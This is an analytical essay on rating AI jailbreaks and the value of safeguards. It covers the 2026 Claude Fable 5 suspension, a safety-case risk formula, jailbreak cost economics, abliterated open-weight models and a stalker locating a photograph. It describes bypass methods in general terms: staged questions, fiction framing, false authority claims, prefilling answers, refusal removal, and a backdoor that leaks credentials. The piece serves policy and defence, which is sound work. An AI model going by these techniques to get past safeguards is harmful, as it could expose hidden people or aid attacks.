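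In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes four axes for rating jailbreaks. Three resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one question, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth matters because, as the biology agent showed, a jailbreak that preserves the quality of one answer may not preserve it over a long project.

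0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the outputs are. The score doesn't account for what an attacker could get elsewhere, so the Log4Shell example could get the same score today as in 2021.

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that CVSS often misled people because it didn't account for where the flawed software was running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, but Anthropic's four axes don't include that difference. The article also questions whether companies should own the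 system that rates failures in their own products.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The draft scale grew out of a dispute over a single jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with unusually cautious classifiers. According to press reports summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, Amazon told senior US officials two days later that its researchers had got the model to provide restricted information related to cyberattacks. One source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

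On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard. Most other public information about the government's reasons comes from officials speaking to reporters. According to CNAS, the administration described the source of the jailbreak report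 as a "highly credible trusted partner".

Some of the officials' complaints were about Anthropic's response. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official said the company had lost the government's trust through its "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the company's position said it had not heard of any threat to national security when it suddenly got 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

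More seriously, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from China and that the White House had never mentioned this suspicion in their talks.

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak provided no uplift. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day as the directive, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

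On June 30, Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also said every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If this is correct, an attacker would have gained no capability, and Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 on the scale that Anthropic published a few days later. The safeguard still failed in one respect, because writing code that exploits a flaw belongs to a category that Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should block. However, Anthropic described the finding as a borderline case of routine defensive work.

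The comparison with weaker models shows that Fable 5's answers in Amazon's report were nothing special, but the same technique might have produced something special on harder code. To rule this out, someone would have to use the technique on flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class of model, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

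The two sides may also have been judging different things. Anthropic asked what this jailbreak gave an attacker, while officials may have been more worried that an outside team had found it so quickly, or that the company didn't withdraw the model when they asked. A severity score would not resolve either concern.

On June 26, the government let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and a letter from Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. The government lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had "worked closely" with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

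In the meantime, Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which helped it get its model back. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false positives in coding. If weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report, the classifier kept almost nothing from attackers while blocking some legitimate help for programmers.

Much of this account depends on Anthropic's word. The company ran the comparison with weaker models itself, and its announcement doesn't include the prompts or outputs that others would need to repeat it. The 99% figure is also Anthropic's own. Resilient Cyber writes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified it, but Anthropic's announcement says only that the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government's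 decision to lift the controls is consistent with this secondhand praise, but it could also have been a political compromise.

According to Anthropic, no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But the company's own safety document for the model, cited by CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This jailbreak sounds more worrying than what Amazon found, since an attacker could use it for sustained work. How worrying it is depends on how many kinds of request it worked for and whether weaker models could have done the same tasks.

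A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards by disguising the characters in his requests and presenting the requests as fiction. The claim is unconfirmed, and Resilient Cyber calls the jailbreak "alleged". Anthropic said at the end of June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor, but that is also only its own assessment. To judge Pliny's claim, an independent tester would need to check whether the answers were correct, how many different requests the method worked on, and whether a weaker model without safeguards gave the same answers.

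Anthropic objected that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. This has some theoretical support. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every attack. A government that wants to allow any models therefore has to decide which jailbreaks matter. CNAS recommends a permanent process in which officials reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response. Such a process would have given an independent answer on uplift, about which both sides gave the public little evidence.

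### One correct answer about one person

Anthropic designed its scale for cyberattacks. Applying the same four axes to a sensitive inference leads to some odd results.

Suppose a man is looking for a former partner who has moved away to escape him. He knows which city she lives in and has one photograph taken from her new balcony. A chatbot refuses to say where the picture was taken, so he breaks the question into smaller ones and gets the name of the street.

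The capability gain could easily be zero. Several other models might name the same street, and a skilled investigator could work it out from the same clues. The jailbreak would then rate only CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, even though the man now knows where she lives. A fairer baseline would be what this man would have found without the model. If he can't read the clues himself, can't afford an investigator and wouldn't have tried another chatbot, the model gave him all the uplift he needed.

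Jailbreaks get the top score for capability gain if they produce expert-level work or speed up experts. That makes sense for cyberattacks, where experts can do the most damage, but less sense for stalking. A stalker may need only one fact and no expertise, and he may be dangerous because of his relationship to the victim.

Log4Shell also became less dangerous because the scanners that made the jailbreak worthless to attackers help companies find and repair the flaw. The woman gains no comparable defence when every chatbot can work out where her balcony is. She may not know that he has seen the photograph, and taking it down wouldn't help if he had already saved a copy. As other models caught up, the uplift from any one model would fall, but her risk would stay the same or rise.

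Breadth has a similar problem. A jailbreak that reveals only where photographs were taken would score low because it unlocks one kind of answer. For inferences about people, it would make more sense to count the people a technique exposes than the kinds of request it unlocks.

The two remaining axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, fit the case better. Asking in stages takes little skill, and many people would think of it without reading about it, so the technique would score highly on both. On Anthropic's scale, neither score would count if the capability gain were zero.

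Worse answers wouldn't protect the woman much either. None of the tests of the jailbreak tax involved photographs or people's posts, so the loss of accuracy for such questions is unknown. But if it were 7.7%, the average for Opus 4.6, and the model would otherwise name the right street 30% of the time, the man's chance would fall only to about 28%. A weapons project with ten steps can fail at any of them, while he has just one question and can compare the answer with the photograph.

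Anthropic's draft fits her situation best where it makes an exception for a single output so severe that it justifies a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. In cybersecurity, that output could be an unknown flaw in very widely used software. For a person in hiding, it would be her address. A scale for sensitive inferences would have to start from that exception and first rate the harm that the worst correct answer could do to the person it was about.

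## How the difficulty of a jailbreak affects the value of the protection

The benefit of making a jailbreak harder depends on how many attackers give up as a result, how much damage they would have done, and what they do instead. Doubling the effort a jailbreak takes therefore doesn't necessarily prevent twice as much harm.

### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate the effect of a jailbreak's difficulty on the value of the protection. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is meant to show that safeguards on an imaginary AI assistant, which could help novices cause large-scale harm, keep the expected damage below a chosen limit.

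The developer first pays a red team, people who attack the safeguards to find their weaknesses. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a real attacker would need to ask. The developer then records how many of these each red teamer gets answered and how long it takes. An answer scores between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Red teamers keep their accounts when the monitoring catches them, but the developer adds time to their total for each ban they would have received. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. From these results the developer estimates *E(r)*, the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards on *r* requests.

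The next step is to calculate the risk:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt, *f(t)* is the distribution of time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Experts estimate most of these inputs, and tests of the unprotected model measure how much it helps attackers.

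The developer calculates the risk once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the assistant's uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the wrong curve, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r ÷ Q* days without safeguards and *r ÷ Q + E(r)* days with them. The model assumes that the novice gets equally far either way:

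*p-with-safeguards(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p-without-safeguards(r ÷ Q)*

In the invented example below, safeguards triple the time everything takes. A novice who works for three months therefore gets only as far as he would have in one month without safeguards.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance of success, assistant without safeguards | Chance of success, assistant with safeguards |
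|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.23% | 1.9% | 0.45% |

The assistant raises the average chance of success from 0.23% to 1.9% without safeguards, but only to 0.45% with them. The safeguards prevent about 87% of the added risk, even though all of these novices can get past them.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious inputs. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but an assistant that makes an attack look easy might lead more people to try. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false if one person publishes a jailbreak and others use it.

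The researchers simulated a published jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the limit because novices still had a lot of work to do, so a developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be in time. Other inputs would give a different delay, and the researchers say a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

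The model also leaves out anyone with real expertise or more than $30,000, so a developer can't learn much from it about a group like GTG-1002.

The formula's weakest assumption may be that attackers keep using the assistant however much the safeguards slow them down. If safeguards made everything in the example take five times as long, a novice with 12 months would get only as far as he would in 2.4 months with an unprotected assistant, which might give him a 1.5% chance of success. But he had a 2% chance with no assistant at all. According to the formula, the safeguards would make the world safer than it was before the assistant existed. In practice he would stop using the assistant, so safeguards can at best return attackers to what they could do without it.

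The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The model is most useful for identifying which facts a developer would need, such as how much attackers will spend.

### Value rises in steps

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 attackers who all want the same help from a model, 900 would spend up to $50 on a jailbreak, 90 up to $1,000, and 10 up to $50,000. The table shows how many give up at different jailbreak prices, and how much harm this prevents under two assumptions about which attackers are dangerous.

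| Price of the cheapest jailbreak | Attackers stopped | Harm prevented if all are equally dangerous | Harm prevented if each of the richest 10 does 1,000 times as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 900 | 90% | 8.2% |
| $300 | 900 | 90% | 8.2% |
| $14,200 | 990 | 99% | 9.0% |
| $51,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

A developer that makes its model five times as expensive to jailbreak, raising the price from $60 to $300, stops nobody else, because everyone who can pay $60 can also pay $300. Raising it to $14,200 stops another 90 people. These prices are close to the ones that Timm and colleagues estimated for real models, but the budgets are invented. Real budgets would be more spread out, so the value of the protection would rise steeply in some price ranges and barely in others, but nobody has published good data on where those ranges are.

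If the ten richest attackers cause nearly all the harm, even a safeguard that costs $14,200 to jailbreak prevents only 9% of it. In that case, a safeguard could stop 99% of attackers and still prevent very little harm.

The last column may be too pessimistic, though, because it counts all the harm the ten would do, not just the harm the model adds. A group with $50,000 can hire an expert, so it may gain little from a chatbot. The 90 people in the middle may depend on one much more. This is why Clymer and colleagues concentrate on novices. If that focus is right, the step from $300 to $14,200 is worth more than it appears in the table.

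Tests that distinguish between kinds of attacker would help settle this. In a study of fraud, AISI tested 14 models in scenarios involving non-technical people, skilled individuals and organised groups. It assessed, among other things, whether the models gathered relevant information more effectively than a basic web search.

### The price of the next model

Attackers can also go elsewhere. Their outside option is the cheapest other way to get the same result, such as another model or a human expert. If a jailbreak of one model costs *J* and the outside option costs *O*, a sensible attacker pays

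*the lower of J and O*

Once *J* is higher than *O*, making the model harder to jailbreak adds no protection. In the example, a company might raise the cost of jailbreaking its model from $300 to $14,200 while a rival's equally capable model can still be jailbroken for $300. The 90 attackers in the middle would switch to the rival's model, and the total harm would stay the same.

Improving only the weakest model can be just as futile. If the cost of jailbreaking it rose from $60 to $14,200, the 100 remaining attackers would switch to the $300 model, which they can all afford. The number of attackers stopped rises from 900 to 990 only if both companies improve their safeguards. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards addresses this problem by asking every developer to adopt defences that some competitors already use.

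Changing models takes an attacker time and may attract attention. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who may find a weak model, settle for a less severe attack, or alert a security team. But if a weak model is available, the attacker can succeed quickly.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack that needed little skill, and got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. The table also shows what their time would cost at $200 an hour.

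| Attack | Time needed | Cost at $200 an hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model | 15 minutes | $50 | 100% |
| A false claim to special authority | 45 minutes | $150 | 99.6% |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer for it | 150 minutes | $500 | 99.6% |

All 1,000 attackers in the example had the means to use the public jailbreak. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could block these attacks on its own service, where the researchers ran their tests, but it can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

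Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used this outside option themselves. They had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the harmful requests for their leaderboard, then used open-weight models to rate the most technical requests because commercial models often refused to rate them.

Six months later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported a similar weakness in a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. The model helped with 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly and up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer.

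### Models without safeguards

People who download a model don't need to jailbreak it, because they can remove its refusals. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others have the weights.

The usual method, abliteration, switches off refusal inside the model, much as Arditi and colleagues did. It is free and takes only minutes for a small model, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In late September 2026, Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or free of safeguards. In 2024, an abliterated version of a new open model took more than 24 days on average to appear online. It now takes less than three, according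 to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*.

These figures come from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that tested how models respond to questions a terrorist might ask. All 13 of the stripped models it tested failed, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety before abliteration and about 3 afterwards. Attackers don't need to know how to abliterate a model, because they can buy a chatbot built on a stripped one. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes a self-identified Nazi who sold such a chatbot for $14.88, a price he seems to have chosen for its neo-Nazi symbolism.

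Safeguards on commercial models would be pointless if attackers always chose a free model instead, but the evidence on what they choose is mixed. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But the members of Boko Haram who described their use of AI mostly named commercial chatbots, and the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude.

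CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This finding probably refers to stripped models, because the group has also recorded more than 30 attacks or plots in which some AI tool gave practical help. Use of stripped models would be hard to detect, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no records with an AI company.

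An attacker who uses a free model also needs suitable hardware, or a host that won't check how the model is used, and has to trust whoever modified it. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba, causing it to reveal a project's login credentials when a trigger appeared. A criminal who downloads a model with its safeguards removed from a stranger could get one with a similar backdoor.

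### Why a lead of a few months still matters

Attackers' option to use another model puts a firm limit on a safeguard's value only if that model is equally good. Suppose the 90 attackers in the middle would each have a 10% chance of success with the best model and a 4% chance with a free one. If the safeguards push them all to the free model, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 9 to 3.6, even though every attacker has found a way around the safeguards.

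A model that complies with a harmful request may still give poor help. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Tech Against Terrorism's test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. The gap between compliance and useful help is probably much narrower for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that an August version refused none of 840 security tasks and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model. Fireworks sells access to DeepSeek's model, so it has an interest in this result, although its own test scored another model higher.

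Capability leads tend to shrink, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States. But even a temporary lead has value. If the best model is six months ahead and the 90 attackers start at an even rate over a year, 45 of them start while there is no equally good alternative. Some will wait for one, but in cybersecurity, defenders can use those months to find and repair the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

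Open models may also become a weaker alternative to jailbreaking. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If new open models fall further behind in offensive skills, strong safeguards on the leading commercial models will be worth more. Older open models will remain available, but they will become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws these models can find.

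How much credit a safeguard deserves depends on what the model is compared with. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as what a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. It isn't obvious whether a free chatbot with no safeguards counts as a conventional tool. If it does, the uplift from most new models will look small.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI then compared it with other open and closed models. The trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk level in biology. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with a competitor's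 latest, the total risk can grow a great deal even though each developer finds that its own model adds little.

### One target or 100,000

Inferences about people need a different calculation because the number of answers attackers want varies widely. A stalker wants to find one person, while a profiler, such as a data broker or a hostile government, might want the names behind 100,000 anonymous accounts.

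A high one-time cost for a jailbreak may deter the stalker, who has one target, but would hardly affect the profiler, who can reuse the jailbreak. If it costs $300, the stalker spends $300 on one person, while the profiler spends $0.003 per person across 100,000 people. Lermen and colleagues' agent cost at least $1 for each person it tried to identify, so the jailbreak would add at most 0.3% to the profiler's bill.

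Costs and limits that apply to each request do the opposite.

| Safeguard | Effect on a stalker with one target | Effect on a profiler with 100,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak costs $300 to find | $300 | $300, or $0.003 per person |
| Each request costs an extra $0.10 in effort | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Each account gets 20 requests a day | No delay | 5,000 days with one account, or 10 days with 500 |

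Developers could combine the two, but both have gaps. A stalker who asks in stages may pay close to nothing instead of $300. The profiler can escape daily limits by running an open-weight model. Buying hardware and hiring an engineer is hard to justify for one target, but costs little per target when there are 100,000. Some open-weight models were among the best at identifying people in Wen and Li's tests, so the profiler may not have to accept worse answers.

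A technical lead is also worth less when a stalker asks a model about someone in an old photograph, because that person can't use the extra months to fix a flaw. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. If the developer repairs its safeguards a month after the stalker gets his answer, the repair comes too late to help his target.

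This leaves a smaller benefit. Many people who might look up a neighbour or a former partner have no technical skill, don't know about open-weight models and would be embarrassed to hire an investigator. Their realistic alternatives are much worse than the best one available, so a refusal that takes some effort to get around can still stop some of them.

### What legitimate users pay

A harder jailbreak often means more false positives, and that cost has to come off the value of the protection:

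*net value = harm prevented − (harmless requests blocked × average loss per block)*

Suppose a service gets 100 million harmless requests a month, and a stricter classifier raises the share blocked from 0.05% to 0.5%. The service then blocks 450,000 more harmless requests. If each block wastes $0.50 worth of a user's time, users lose $225,000 worth of time a month.

The cost of the stricter classifier is easy to justify for a biological attack that would do $10 billion of damage, because the classifier pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an attack by 1 in 44,000 each month. But if attackers can get equally good help from a free model, it doesn't lower the chance at all and the $225,000 is wasted. The same margin can therefore be worthwhile on the world's most capable model and a mistake on one that is a year behind.

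Money is a poor measure of a safeguard's value when the safeguard protects people from being found. If the 450,000 blocked requests were questions about holiday pictures, and the stricter classifier stopped one stalker a month, the developer would have to weigh a small annoyance for many people against a possible murder. The annoyed people are its customers, but the person at risk may not be, so a company that listens only to complaints will probably block too little.

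Once attackers have an easier alternative to jailbreaking a model, making its safeguards even harder to break is pointless, and the money might do more good elsewhere. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests preparing society for misuse, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This reduces the harm from every model, including those with no safeguards.

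### Does a breakable safeguard breed false confidence?

Some critics think a weak safeguard can be worse than it looks because people rely on it. Tests by Tech Against Terrorism give this view some support. Models gave a usable answer just under 2% of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist, but 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Adam Hadley, the group's founder, told The National that a model like this has been made polite rather than safe.

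A customer who asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro a few dangerous questions would have seen it refuse every time, and might have wrongly concluded that it was well protected. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, saw a similar pattern when it tested the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available in spring 2026. All four refused at first but produced a plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. The article argues that how much this failure matters depends on the other defences behind the chatbots, most of which are unfinished.

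False confidence would do damage if it led a government to neglect those defences, or a developer to release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would. A safety case could contribute to false confidence, because a precise estimate of risk can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. Clymer and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, that very cautious estimates cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

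These tests show that confidence in some safeguards would be misplaced, but not how many people have that confidence or whether anyone has taken greater risks because of it. Removing the safeguards would end that confidence, but in the earlier example it would also let in the 900 attackers kept out by the $60 price of a jailbreak. It makes more sense to keep the safeguards and publish how long they took to break. FAR.AI does something like this when it warns that a good result on its leaderboard "is not a certificate of safety".

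Publishing how hard a safeguard is to jailbreak helps governments and companies, which can read the report and plan accordingly. It does less for people who share photographs. Suppose each picture a woman posts has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading a stalker to her home, and would have twice that chance if chatbots never refused to locate photographs. With ten pictures online, the refusals cut her risk from about 1% to 0.5%. If she hears that chatbots won't locate private photographs and posts 30 instead, her risk is about 1.5%, higher than the 1% she would face with ten pictures and no refusals.
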